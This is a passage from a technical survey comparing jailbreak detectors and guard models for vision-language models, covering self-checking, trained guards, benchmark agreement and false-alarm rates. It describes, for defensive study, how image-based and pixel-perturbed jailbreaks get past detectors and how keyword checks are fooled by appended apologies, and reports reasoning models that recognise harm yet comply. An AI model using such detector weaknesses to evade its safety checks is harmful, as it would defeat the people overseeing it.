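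Fang and colleagues' low AUROCs on two of the three mixtures could come from this kind of coarse scoring, or from fine-grained scores that rank prompts in the wrong order. In their tests, much larger VLMs mostly did better with nearly the same instructions, so the wording alone doesn't explain the weak results. The warning that a request may contain an attack could also raise every score. A uniform increase wouldn't change the AUROC, but it would raise the FPR at a fixed threshold.

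An operator who can see token probabilities can use the probability of "yes" in response to ECSO's question as a finer score than the word itself. This resembles Zhao and colleagues' first-token classifier, except that the token answers a question about safety. The operator would still have to test whether the probabilities rank attacks above harmless prompts.

### Models that reason before answering

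Many newer VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, so they can judge the request without a separate check. Evidence from 2025 shows that this often fails. *SafeMLRM* (2025) found that when a VLM's reasoning was unsafe, its final answer was safe in only 12.4% of cases. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps* (2026) cites earlier findings that training multimodal models to reason often made them easier to jailbreak.

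Recognising harm doesn't guarantee a refusal either. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) describes text-only models that identify a request as harmful early in their reasoning but then overturn that judgement and comply. *V-DEAL* (2026) studies a similar gap between recognising harmful content in videos and refusing to help.

ECSO acts on a yes verdict immediately, so the model's later reasoning can't overturn it. Training can also make the model's judgement during reasoning more reliable. *Think in Safety* (2025) fine-tuned multimodal reasoning models on examples that included reasoning about safety, and the models improved on several safety benchmarks because they learned to correct themselves before answering.

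## Using a separate model as the judge

In ECSO, the same VLM writes the answer and checks it, so one gap in its training can affect both steps. An operator can instead use a separately trained guard model to check the answer. One guard can serve several assistants, and retraining it doesn't change how those assistants answer.

### What training adds to a judge

A general model asked whether something is harmful has no fixed definition of harm, so developers of a guard model usually write a list of harm categories, collect examples labelled against that list, and fine-tune a model to reproduce the labels. The guard model then replies in a set format, such as "safe", or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated.

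The set format also makes it easy to obtain a score. Before a language model chooses a token, it computes a raw value z for every token in its vocabulary. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard that answers "yes" if the content breaks a rule, and they compare the values of only two tokens:

score = exp(z for "yes") / (exp(z for "yes") + exp(z for "no"))

If "yes" has a value of 1.0 and "no" a value of 2.5, the score is 0.18. The content passes at the default threshold of 0.5, but an operator who wants to catch more attacks could lower the threshold to 0.15, which would flag it. The same calculation works for "unsafe" and "safe".

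The score may not be reliable as a probability. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measured the average gap between guards' confidence and their accuracy on seven text benchmarks. The gap was 9.5 percentage points for Llama Guard 3, 12.7 for Llama Guard 4 (Meta's 2025 guard for text and images), and 25.8 for the smallest Granite Guardian model. Llama Guard 4 also had an average loss of 1.69 on the correct label. A guard that always gave a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, so Llama Guard 4 must have given some wrong labels extremely high probabilities.

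Poor calibration doesn't lower AUROC if the guard still ranks harmful content above harmless content. But an operator can't assume that a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm, and should choose the threshold using examples from the service's own traffic.

### Llama Guard 3 Vision

Meta's first Llama Guard models processed only text. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, extended the family to conversations about images by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 Vision, a VLM with 11 billion parameters. The guard receives the conversation with one image, an instruction to classify either the user's message or the assistant's, and a numbered list of 13 harm categories. The categories include violent crimes, weapons of mass destruction, hate, privacy, defamation and false information about how to vote.

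The training set had 22,500 examples for classifying requests and 40,034 for classifying responses. People wrote prompts to go with images, and Meta's Llama models generated harmless responses and, with jailbreaks, harmful ones. Human annotators or the largest Llama 3.1 model labelled the examples. During training, Chi and colleagues shuffled the category numbers and randomly left out categories that an example didn't violate, so that the guard would learn to use the category list it was given instead of memorising its format.

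They compared the guard with GPT-4o, which they prompted with the same categories, on an internal Meta test set.

| Judge and task | Precision | TPR | F1 | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, requests | 89.1% | 62.3% | 73.3% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o, requests | 54.4% | 84.3% | 66.1% | 48.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, responses | 96.1% | 91.6% | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| GPT-4o, responses | 57.9% | 78.8% | 66.7% | 24.3% |

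The comparison disadvantages GPT-4o. It sometimes refused to classify the material, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as "unsafe", which would raise its false positive rate whenever the material was harmless. The guard had also been trained on the test's list of categories.

Llama Guard 3 Vision missed more than a third of the harmful requests but only about one in twelve harmful responses. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguous requests. If a user asks "how do I buy this" about a picture of several objects, the request may be harmless or harmful depending on which object the user means, which the response usually makes clear.

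The precision figures would be much lower in ordinary use. The reported rates imply that about 40% of the test requests and 30% of the test responses were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, about 11% of flagged requests and 37% of flagged responses would actually be unsafe.

Chi and colleagues' tests also show that attackers can manipulate the guard itself into classifying harmful content as safe.

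### A detector that reads only the answer

*MLLM-Protector* (Pi, Han and colleagues, January 2024) does not use the picture in its check. Pi and colleagues first tried to make LLaVA-7B itself safer by fine-tuning it on about 60,000 image-text pairs with harmless answers. Afterwards, attacks that used pictures of written words succeeded slightly more often (63.6%, up from 61.1%), and the model's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability, fell from 30.5 to 19.5. Pi and colleagues therefore left the VLM unchanged and added two separate models after it.

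The first is a harm detector. They took OpenLLaMA-3B, a small text-only model, and replaced the layer that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number, φ. For an answer a, the training loss is

loss = −[ h × log φ(a) + (1 − h) × log(1 − φ(a)) ]

where h is 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a harmful one. If the detector gives a harmless answer a score of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. The same score for a harmful answer costs 2.30. The training data combined about 10,000 questions for which ChatGPT had written a safe and a harmful answer, an existing collection of labelled answers, and ordinary answers about images.

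If the detector flags an answer, a second model based on LLaMA-7B rewrites it. This model receives the typed question and the harmful answer, but not the picture.

Pi and colleagues tested the system on six categories of MM-SafetyBench. With the benchmark's default pictures, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-7B fell from 61.1% to 13.1%. The drop varied widely by category. The rate fell from 77.3% to zero for attacks about illegal activity, but only from 53.2% to 42.2% for those about pornography. The later version of *MM-SafetyBench* (2023) compares these results with a simpler defence, an added instruction telling the VLM to refuse harmful requests. The instruction did better on pornography, where 11.9% of attacks succeeded, but worse on illegal activity, where 5.2% did.

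On the image questions, the detector caught 99.9% of the harmful answers but also wrongly flagged 15.1% of the harmless ones. The complete system nevertheless left LLaVA-7B's MM-Vet score almost unchanged, at 30.9. The rewriting model may have preserved the content of harmless answers, or the detector may have flagged fewer answers on MM-Vet than on its own test set.

Pi and colleagues also measured the perplexity of prepared harmful and harmless answers. With text alone, the harmful answers had an average perplexity of 1.93 and the harmless ones 1.24. With a malicious picture, the order reversed, to 1.60 for harmful answers and 1.99 for harmless ones. A detector that looks for high perplexity would therefore rate the harmless answers as more suspicious when the malicious picture is present.

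### Guards that write out their reasoning

Several guards from 2025 and 2026 explain their reasoning before giving a verdict. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) built one, *GuardReasoner-VL*, from Qwen2.5-VL, in versions with three and seven billion parameters. They trained it on 123,000 examples, which include texts, images and text-image pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each example, but it was given the correct label and told not to mention it. The guard therefore learned from justifications of known answers, which may sound convincing without showing how a model would reach the verdict by itself.

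A second stage used reinforcement learning on harder cases. Liu and colleagues ran the guard four times on each example and kept those that it got wrong every time. They also joined pairs of examples and labelled the result harmful if either part was, to teach the guard to find harmful material among harmless material. The reward was

reward = (score − 1) / min(length, β)²

The score is 1 if the verdicts on the request and the response are both right, and 0.5 if only one is. The length of the reasoning is measured as a fraction of the maximum. If both verdicts are correct, the reward is zero at any length. With one mistake and β at 1, the reward is −2 at half the maximum length and −0.5 at the full length, so training encourages longer reasoning when the guard would otherwise be wrong. A version that uses fewer tokens sets β to one-sixth, so reasoning beyond that length no longer reduces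 the penalty. For the seven-billion-parameter guard, this cut the average output from 208 to 180 tokens and lowered F1 from 78.3% to 77.2%.

Liu and colleagues compared their guard with other judges on SPA-VL-Eval, which contains 3,282 image conversations. The table gives F1 scores, including those for two commercial moderation services, from OpenAI and Microsoft Azure.

| Judge | Requests | Responses |
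|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 63.0% | 47.2% |
| Azure Content Safety API | 43.6% | 39.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 54.9% | 41.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, prompted | 66.0% | 60.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 85.6% | 73.2% |

The scores for the two services don't show how well OpenAI or Microsoft protects its own assistants, which may have other classifiers around them.

Llama Guard 3 Vision's F1 for responses was 93.8% on Meta's test but 41.4% here. A prompted general model did better than this guard, so special training doesn't guarantee an advantage on new data. GuardReasoner-VL's training data included half of SPA-VL's training set, which probably contributed to its lead along with its reasoning. Liu and colleagues did find that training with the reasoning worked better than training on the same data without it.

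The guard in *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also reads the assistant's reasoning, along with the question and the answer. On the paper's own test, it had an average F1 of 93.1%, compared with 73.3% for Llama Guard 3 Vision. *OmniGuard* (2025) and *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) apply reasoning guards to text, images, video and audio. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni*, Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion parameters, and Meta made it by cutting down Llama 4 Scout, a larger general model.

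*Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (Singh, Doshi and colleagues, 2026) describes an NVIDIA guard model that can work with or without reasoning. The model is a four-billion-parameter Gemma 3, fine-tuned to read a request, an image and an answer together. Almost all of its human-labelled training images were real photographs or text on a plain background, because generated pictures in older safety datasets are often blurry and unlike those users submit.

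On requests with images, the guard's average F1 was 81%, compared with 68% for the general Gemma model. Without reasoning, the guard took 76 milliseconds to judge an image and text, and Llama Guard 4 took 118. Reasoning made the guard slower and did not consistently raise F1 when the guard applied an operator's rules. Singh and colleagues recommend reasoning for audits and policy reviews, where someone will read the explanation.

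### Two checks that disagree on the same answer

Researchers also need judges to decide whether an attack worked. Many experiments use a keyword check like the one in Gradient Cuff, and count an attack as successful if the answer contains no refusal phrase. Others give the answer to a guard model. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) compared a keyword check with Llama Guard on six VLMs' answers to four collections of attacks.

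They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose the keyword check counts 60 of 100 attacks as successful and Llama Guard counts 30. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would agree on about 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of the answers. If they agree on only 40%, kappa is −0.11, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

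Across Guo and colleagues' 24 combinations of model and attack collection, kappa ranged from −0.31 to 0.05, so the two checks agreed about as often as expected by chance, and often less. They could still have agreed on most answers. If both checks count 90 of 100 attacks as successful, they would agree 82% of the time by chance. But a defence that looks strong under one check could look weak under the other.

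Guo and colleagues show how this can happen with a sham defence that instructs a VLM to answer every question and then add "I'm sorry". Suppose a user asks for help with a fraud, and the model gives complete instructions and then apologises. The keyword check finds the apology and records a refusal. A guard that reads the whole answer should find the instructions and correctly record a successful attack.

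With this instruction, the measured success rate of FigStep, a set of attacks that put harmful requests in images as text, fell from between 45.8% and 65.6% to zero on three VLMs. InternVL2-8B also appeared to refuse every harmless question in MM-Vet, but its accuracy fell only slightly, so it was still answering them.

The keyword check can also count failed attacks as successful. Guo and colleagues found that it did this with Qwen2.5, which often declined harmful requests without using any of the listed phrases. The check would make the same mistake with a harmless answer that misreads the picture. Llama Guard isn't a perfect reference either, because its results depend on its categories.

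### Putting a text-only guard in front

Guo and colleagues propose LLM-Pipeline, which sends the typed text to a text-only model, such as Llama 3.1, and passes the request to the VLM only if that model doesn't reject it. Images can weaken a VLM's safety training, so the pipeline relies on the text-only model's training instead. Some versions also give the judge a caption written by another VLM, or a warning that names the type of harm to look for.

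The table gives the share of attacks that got past Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters, according to a keyword check.

| Attacks | Text only | Text and caption | Text, caption and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSafe | 0.7% | Not tested | Not tested |
| VLGuard, safe picture with unsafe request | 79.6% | 71.7% | 31.0% |
| MM-SafetyBench, scene with written words | 80.1% | 47.0% | 42.1% |

The method works well on VLSafe because the typed requests are openly malicious. It does much worse when the model must combine the text with the picture, even if the model has a caption. The warning helps, but it names the test question's category, which an operator wouldn't know.

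FigStep shows why a low attack success rate can mislead. Its typed text is harmless, and the danger is in the picture. Llama 3.1 received only the text but still stopped about 74% of these attacks, and 92% with the warning. It can't have detected the harm in the picture. It may have classed the wording as suspicious, or replied that it could not see an image, which a keyword check might count as a refusal. In either case, it would probably reject the same text with a harmless picture.

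Guo and colleagues use LLM-Pipeline to show that the safety training already in language models can give good results without a sophisticated defence designed for VLMs. They don't present it as a better defence to build on. On LLaVA-1.5, though, it balanced refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones better than the two VLM defences they tested, both of which refused many harmless requests to describe a picture.

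### Harmless requests, missing categories

Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as harm. Guo and colleagues examined VLGuard requests that Llama 3.1 had let through and saw little risk in two of them, one asking about the brand and price of a bottle of alcohol and the other asking who the actors in a picture were. Chi and colleagues, however, trained Llama Guard 3 Vision to classify an answer as a privacy violation if it tries to identify a real person in an image, even incorrectly. Under that rule, an answer naming the actors would be a violation.

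Other false alarms come from harmless content that resembles a listed harm. Singh and colleagues measured an average FPR of 3.0% for their guard on screenshots, documents and diagrams, and 2.6% for Llama Guard 4. Most of their guard's false alarms came from scanned documents and forms, which can look like private information. A résumé does contain private information, so a guard might flag an honest candidate's address and telephone number.

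A fixed list of harm categories also leaves gaps. It usually doesn't include unfair praise for a job candidate, and Llama Guard 3 Vision's elections category covers false statements about voting procedures but not an answer that favours one party. Better training on the existing categories wouldn't close these gaps.

Newer guards are designed to make the list flexible. Shieldstral, the guard of Calvi and colleagues, answers a yes-or-no question that the operator writes, so a mental health service and a cybersecurity company can apply different rules. Its 54.1 million training examples often pair the same content with two questions. For a text encouraging arson, for example, the answer is "yes" to one question and "no" to another about a related harm. This teaches the guard to answer the specific question instead of flagging anything dangerous.

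Calvi and colleagues tested this on text, using categories designed separately from the training categories. Shieldstral reached an F1 of 91.3%, compared with 94.1% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a much larger OpenAI guard that reasons before giving its verdict. On three image benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 83.8% and OmniGuard, the next best, averaged 77.6%. Those benchmarks contain requests and images but no answers, so they don't measure how well Shieldstral judges what a VLM writes about an image.

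*SingGuard* (2026) similarly checks content against each of the operator's rules in turn. It cites earlier evidence that guards trained on fixed rules can do worse when the rules change. The guard in *ProGuard* (2025) starts from a fixed list of categories and can name a new one when none fits, but it must still recognise that the content is unsafe. An operator writing a custom rule has to anticipate the harm or make the rule broad enough to cover it without flagging many ordinary answers.

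### Answers that are harmful only with the picture

A detector that reads only the answer, like MLLM-Protector's, cannot judge some responses. "Yes, you can eat that" is harmless if the picture shows an apple but dangerous if it shows a poisonous mushroom. A sentence that names a person may be ordinary conversation, or it may identify a stranger in a photograph. A detector needs the picture to distinguish these cases, and the user's question to determine what "that" refers to.

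A guard that receives the request, image and answer hasn't necessarily learned to combine them. Calvi and colleagues labelled pictures with accompanying text as unsafe if either part was unsafe. That rule never gives an unsafe label to two parts that are harmless separately, so those examples can't teach a guard to recognise when such parts are harmful together. Singh and colleagues' guard reads the request, image and answer together, but they report that few public benchmarks have safety labels for answers that take the image into account. This makes it hard to measure how often any guard misses these harmful combinations.

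## How the methods compare on the same tests

Published results for perplexity, GradSafe, the sampling methods and the judges mostly come from tests with different models, attacks and harmless prompts, so they don't show which detector works best. A few teams have run several detectors on the same requests. The largest such comparison is in the current version of *VLMGuard*, where Fang and colleagues tested their own detector and fifteen others, including GPT-5.4.

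### Three test sets and two VLMs

Fang and colleagues assembled three test sets from existing collections.

| Test set | Attacks | Harmless prompts | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailBreakV | 5,623 | 3,977 | Attacks from JailBreakV-28K, harmless prompts from a collection of image captions |
| MLLMGuard | 587 | 558 | Both kinds from VLGuard, more attacks from MLLMGuard |
| MSSBench | 515 | 636 | Both kinds from VLGuard, more attacks from MSSBench |

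MSSBench tests requests that are unsafe because of the situation in the picture. Five detectors in the next table use a VLM's probabilities, gradients or answers, and a sixth, VLMGuard, is a classifier trained on a VLM's activations. All six ran on LLaVA-1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about seven billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 Vision and GPT-5.4 judge a prompt by themselves, so their scores don't depend on the VLM. The table gives AUROC in percent.

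| Detector | JailBreakV, LLaVA | MLLMGuard, LLaVA | MSSBench, LLaVA | Average, LLaVA | Average, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard | 62.71 | 61.08 | 60.22 | 61.34 | 62.15 |
| Perplexity | 81.19 | 52.31 | 50.71 | 61.40 | 63.68 |
| Self-detection | 84.53 | 63.77 | 65.12 | 71.14 | 72.52 |
| GradSafe | 77.35 | 76.12 | 77.82 | 77.10 | 78.32 |
| Gradient Cuff | 92.64 | 71.77 | 71.24 | 78.55 | 80.56 |
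| VLMGuard | 96.58 | 91.94 | 90.47 | 93.00 | 94.79 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 85.39 | 61.41 | 61.90 | 69.57 | Same |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.18 | 86.41 | 87.62 | 89.40 | Same |

The JailBreakV set is much easier than the two VLGuard-based sets for most detectors. Gradient Cuff, self-detection and Llama Guard 3 Vision each score about 19 to 24 points lower on the VLGuard-based sets. GradSafe scores about the same on all three, so it trails Gradient Cuff by 15 points on JailBreakV but leads it by 4 to 7 points on the others. The two detectors have similar averages, which hide this difference.

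Among the judges, size seems to matter more than special training. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL averaged 72.5% as its own judge, and the 72-billion-parameter version averaged 85.3% with nearly the same instructions. GPT-5.4 did better than both. Size isn't enough by itself, though, since Ovis2, an open VLM with 34 billion parameters, averaged only 71.4%. LLaVAGuard, a guard for assessing pictures and cleaning image datasets, scored 51.7% on JailBreakV. Many of that benchmark's attacks are in the typed text, so a guard that concentrates on the picture would miss them.

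Gradient Cuff's AUROC of 94.6% on JailBreakV with Qwen is surprising, because the model rarely refused these attacks. Fang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to judge the smaller model's answers, and it classed 94% to 98% of the answers to attacks in each of the three sets as unsafe. Gradient Cuff's first step counts refusals, so it could have caught few of these prompts, and nearly all of the separation between attacks and harmless prompts must have come from the second step. Fang and colleagues don't explain how they combined the two steps into the single score that an AUROC requires.

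### Why perplexity falls to chance

Perplexity's AUROC drops from 81.2% on JailBreakV to 52.3% and 50.7% on the two VLGuard-based sets. With Qwen it drops from 84.8% to 54.2% and 52.0%. A likely reason is that 20,000 of the 28,000 attacks in JailBreakV-28K are text jailbreaks. When a test set mixes two kinds of attack, the overall AUROC is the average of the separate ones, weighted by their shares:

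AUROC = (20/28) × AUROC for text attacks + (8/28) × AUROC for image attacks

Perplexity's overall AUROC of 81.2% could come from a detector that recognises the wording of text jailbreaks but does no better than guessing on image attacks. If it scored 50% on the image attacks, it would need 94% on the text attacks to reach that overall score. With Qwen, it would need 99%. Fang and colleagues don't report separate scores for text and image attacks, so the true breakdown could be different.

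In VLGuard, a prompt's wording reveals less about whether it is malicious. Fang and colleagues show examples in which one prompt asks for a description of an advertisement and another asks for financial advice based on the same advertisement. Both are ordinary sentences, and neither would have especially high perplexity under a language model. VLGuard labels only the request for advice as malicious, because of what it asks for.

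These scores come from Fang and colleagues' one-token version of perplexity. Computing perplexity over the whole question or a sliding window might raise them a little, but probably not much for harmful requests in plain language.

However, the typed words do contain useful evidence. On the MSSBench set, VLMGuard reached an AUROC of 79.7% with a text-only Qwen2.5 model and 92.0% with the Qwen2.5 VLM, which also received the images. Text alone therefore accounted for most of the improvement over chance. The 12-point gap between the models is only a rough estimate of what the images contributed, because the models also differ in their training.

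### Perturbed images reverse the ranking

The three test sets contain harmful requests and jailbreaks that other researchers collected. They don't include images whose pixels an attacker has optimised against the model. Zhong and colleagues tested such images when they evaluated DE-FIVE, their detector that combines pixel statistics with the image encoder's vectors. They used 200 ordinary photographs and 200 jailbreak images and paired each with the same mix of 50 safe and 100 unsafe questions. The table gives AUROC in percent.

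| Detector | LLaVA-1.6 | Phi-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 69.31 | 94.36 |
| JailGuard | 88.49 | 82.91 |
| GradSafe | 91.09 | 82.77 |
| VLMGuard | 94.27 | 95.74 |
| DE-FIVE | 95.22 | 96.03 |

GradSafe beats perplexity by 22 points on LLaVA-1.6 but trails it by 12 points on Phi-3, a small VLM from Microsoft. Choosing between the two detectors for Phi-3 based on the LLaVA results would therefore mean choosing the worse one.

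Zhong and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and it is hard to explain without knowing what their perplexity baseline measured. They say they used the original methods' public code. But the original perplexity filter uses only the typed text, so it would score exactly 50% on a test that pairs clean and malicious images with the same questions. Scores of 69% and 94% mean the image affected the calculation, either as context for the question or through the model's answer. Zhong and colleagues describe perplexity as a way to find "anomalous responses", which suggests they may have measured the perplexity of the answers.

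If they did, the difference could reflect how each VLM behaves once an image has disrupted it. Garbled or unusual text would have high perplexity, while a fluent harmful answer would not. The attack may also have affected the two models to different degrees. In either case, the result would be specific to this combination of model and attack.

GradSafe's 91% is also puzzling because two-thirds of the questions with harmless photographs were unsafe. GradSafe was designed to give such requests a high score, which would count as a false alarm here. To reach 91%, it must have responded mostly to the perturbed images. That would be useful for detecting jailbreak images, but it differs from the ability that Xie and colleagues demonstrated on text.

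The test's 30,000 malicious prompts also come from only 200 images, each paired with 150 questions. All the images were made with one procedure, so adding more questions can't show whether a detector would recognise images made in another way.

### How many attacks still succeed

*Steering Away from Harm* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) also tested perturbed images, but measured harmful output instead of AUROC. The paper presents ASTRA, which shifts a VLM's activations away from a direction associated with harmful answers. Its supplement compares ASTRA with ECSO, JailGuard and other defences on LLaVA-1.5.

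The attacks either changed each colour value by at most 16, 32 or 64 on a scale from 0 to 255, or had no limit. The next table gives the percentage of jailbreaks that succeeded in each case. Its last column gives the range of a toxicity score from a separate test, in which the user asked the model to continue offensive sentences.

| Defence | 16 steps | 32 steps | 64 steps | No limit | Toxicity score |
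|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.82 | 56.36 | 55.45 | 53.64 | 83.7–85.5 |
| JailGuard | 23.64 | 21.82 | 30.00 | 17.27 | 73.8–77.8 |
| ECSO | 24.55 | 21.82 | 14.55 | 20.00 | 66.8–73.8 |
| ASTRA | 4.55 | 10.91 | 13.64 | 12.43 | 25.1–43.1 |

Averaged over the four limits, ECSO reduced the jailbreak success rate from 54% to 20%, and JailGuard reduced it to 23%. This small difference isn't evidence that ECSO is better. Nearly all the rates are multiples of 1/110, so each is probably based on 110 attempts. If so, 27 attempts succeeded against ECSO at 16 steps and 26 against JailGuard, and the two were tied at 32 steps.

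Even with an unperturbed image and no defence, 13.6% of the jailbreak requests got a harmful answer. The toxicity score was already 75% under the same conditions, so the offensive sentences caused most of the toxic output. ECSO brought the score below this baseline at every limit. JailGuard mostly left it slightly above, perhaps because an answer that continues an offensive sentence can stay much the same when the image changes.

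These figures can't be converted into an AUROC. If JailGuard blocked every request it flagged and did nothing else, it must have flagged about 57% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Its TPR over all attacks could be higher or lower, because the table doesn't count alarms for attacks that the model resisted by itself. The table also omits the FPR, which matters because a defence that blocked every request would reduce the success rate to zero.

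### The same detector in different hands

In all four of these comparisons, including one from *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring*, the researchers' own method came first. This can happen even in fair tests, because a new method that lost would be less likely to appear in a paper. But researchers also know how to tune their own method, and they often run the others with fixed settings.

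Some of these adjustments are large enough to change the ranking. Fang and colleagues chose the layer and other settings of VLMGuard using 100 labelled prompts from the same benchmarks. They also tried reading the activations at three locations within a layer and reported the best one for each model. On LLaVA, the best location was the output of the attention step, where VLMGuard's average was 3.6 points above GPT-5.4's 89.4%. At the location that worked best on Qwen, VLMGuard's average on LLaVA would have been 88.5%, slightly below GPT-5.4's. The abstract of *VLMGuard* reports an average gain of 5.39 points over GPT-5.4, which matches the Qwen result but not the LLaVA one.

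Zhong and colleagues used the results they report to choose the weight that balances DE-FIVE's two parts. For jailbreak images, they gave the pixel-based part a weight of 0.1. With 0.2, the weight they used for another type of attack, DE-FIVE would have scored 93.0% on LLaVA-1.6, below VLMGuard's 94.3%. An operator would have to choose one weight before knowing which attacks would arrive. In *Steering Away from Harm*, ASTRA had the benefit of example images perturbed with the same limit as the test images, while ECSO and JailGuard used no such examples.

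Implementations of the rival methods also differ. Fang and colleagues say they used the default settings from each method's paper, but their one-token perplexity and reduced version of JailGuard depart from them. *Representational Contrastive Scoring* used JailGuard's standard settings. The next table compares AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 in three of the studies.

| Detector | Fang and colleagues, average | *Representational Contrastive Scoring* | Zhong and colleagues, jailbreak images |
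|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 61.4% | Not tested | 69.3% |
| GradSafe | 77.1% | 75.4% | 91.1% |
| JailGuard | 61.3% | 77.8% | 88.5% |

GradSafe leads JailGuard by 16 points in one study and by less than 3 in another, and trails it slightly in the third. The studies used different attacks and different implementations, so the table can't show how much each contributed to the varying results.

The standard settings didn't help JailGuard on every model. *Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports an AUROC of 44.0% on Qwen2.5-VL, worse than guessing, and gives several causes. Qwen consistently refused some attacks and consistently complied with others, however JailGuard altered the image, so its answers varied little. Rotating harmless photographs from VizWiz, a collection of questions from blind people, changed the answers and set off false alarms. The paper also says that its setup of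 JailGuard may not be the best possible.

### Different sources, disputed labels

When harmless prompts and attacks come from different collections, a detector can score well by learning which collection a prompt came from. Image quality, prompt length or a recurring phrase could be enough to identify the collection.

*Representational Contrastive Scoring* shows how much results depend on the test. In a test with harmless prompts from a single collection, a simple detector measured how far each prompt's vector lay from those of familiar harmless prompts. Its AUROC was 99.4% with LLaVA's activations, although it wasn't trained on any attacks. With vectors from FLAVA, a separate model that represents images and text together, the same method reached 97.7%. On a more varied test, classifiers that used FLAVA's vectors reached only about 60% to 62%, even though they were trained on examples of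 attacks. GradSafe scored 85.1% on LLaVA in the easier test and 75.4% in the more varied one.

Fang and colleagues' JailBreakV set has this weakness, and the other two sets have it to a lesser degree. The MSSBench set may be more balanced than its description suggests. Fang and colleagues say its harmless prompts come from VLGuard, but the set has 1,911 harmless prompts across training and testing, and VLGuard has only 1,581. The extra ones probably come from the harmless half of MSSBench.

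Fang and colleagues tested whether differences between data sources explained their results by running VLMGuard on VLGuard alone. VLMGuard's AUROC was 91.1%, close to its scores on the two mixed sets, so it can't have relied mainly on telling the sources apart. They ran the same check on two rival activation detectors but not on perplexity, GradSafe, Gradient Cuff or the judges. They also didn't repeat it for JailBreakV, where the sources differ most.

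Even within one dataset, the labels may not match what an operator wants to block. The VLGuard prompts that Fang and colleagues show as successful detections include requests for medical treatment advice and financial advice. Many services would answer such questions, perhaps with a warning. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as malicious depends on context, and they kept each dataset's labels so that others could compare results.

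This convention can lower the score of a careful judge. Suppose a judge ranks every clearly dangerous request above every harmless one, but treats 27% of the requests labelled malicious as ordinary requests for advice. Those requests would rank no higher than the harmless ones, on average, and its AUROC would be

0.73 × 100% + 0.27 × 50% = 86.5%

GPT-5.4 scored 86.4% on the MLLMGuard set. A general judge like this has only the instruction to estimate the chance of "a harmful or unsafe answer", so it can't learn the benchmark's labelling patterns as a detector trained or tuned on it can. Some of GPT-5.4's apparent errors could therefore be disagreements with the labels, but Fang and colleagues don't report how many.

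### From AUROC to real alarms

Detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of attacks at a low FPR. For example, two hypothetical detectors could both have an AUROC of 77%, close to GradSafe's average on LLaVA. Detector A scores 54% of the attacks higher than any harmless prompt and ranks all other prompts at random. Detector B scores 54% of the harmless prompts lower than any attack and ranks all other prompts at random. At an FPR of 1%, A catches more than half of the attacks and B catches about 2%.

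Fang and colleagues report operating points for VLMGuard on the MLLMGuard set with Qwen, where its AUROC was 94.4%. It caught 74.5% of the attacks at an FPR of 1%, and 33.3% at 0.1%. To catch 95% of the attacks, it had to flag 10.8% of the harmless prompts. How many of the alarms are real also depends on p, the share of all prompts that are malicious:

share of alarms that are real = TPR × p / (TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p))

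If 0.5% of prompts are malicious, as in Fang and colleagues' training pools, 100,000 prompts would include 500 attacks.

| FPR | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.84% | 475 | 10,786 | 4% |
| 1% | 373 | 995 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 166 | 100 | 63% |

At an FPR of 1%, a service that blocked every flagged request would block nearly three harmless requests for each attack it stopped. At 0.1%, most flagged requests would be attacks, but two-thirds of the attacks would go undetected. Fang and colleagues recommend using VLMGuard's score as one signal among several and having people review flagged prompts, instead of blocking requests silently.

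The estimate for an FPR of 0.1% is unreliable because the test set has only 558 harmless prompts. A single false alarm would give an FPR of 0.18%, so the reported figure must describe a threshold that no harmless test prompt exceeded. A detector with a true FPR of 0.5% would have about a 6% chance of raising no false alarms on 558 prompts. With an FPR of 0.5%, only a quarter of the alarms would be real. Measuring an FPR of 0.1% with any confidence would take many thousands of harmless prompts, ideally from the service's own users.

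Fang and colleagues don't report the true positive rate (TPR) at a low false positive rate (FPR) for perplexity, GradSafe, Gradient Cuff, self-detection, Llama Guard 3 Vision or GPT-5.4. Zhong and colleagues report only AUROC. GPT-5.4 comes within five points of VLMGuard's average on LLaVA and six on Qwen, but its TPR at an FPR of 1% could be much higher or much lower than VLMGuard's.

*Representational Contrastive Scoring* reports results for GradSafe and JailGuard only at the thresholds their designers recommended, where both raise far too many false alarms for a busy service. GradSafe caught 96.9% of the attacks on LLaVA and 85.1% on Qwen, at the high false-positive rates given earlier. JailGuard caught 86.0% on LLaVA with an FPR of 35.3%, and 64.1% on Qwen with an FPR of 51.9%. If 0.5% of prompts were malicious, only about one in 134 of GradSafe's alarms on LLaVA would be real, and about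 one in 83 of JailGuard's. Higher thresholds would reduce the false alarms, but the paper doesn't report how many attacks either detector would still catch.

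## Attacks that leave the answer looking normal

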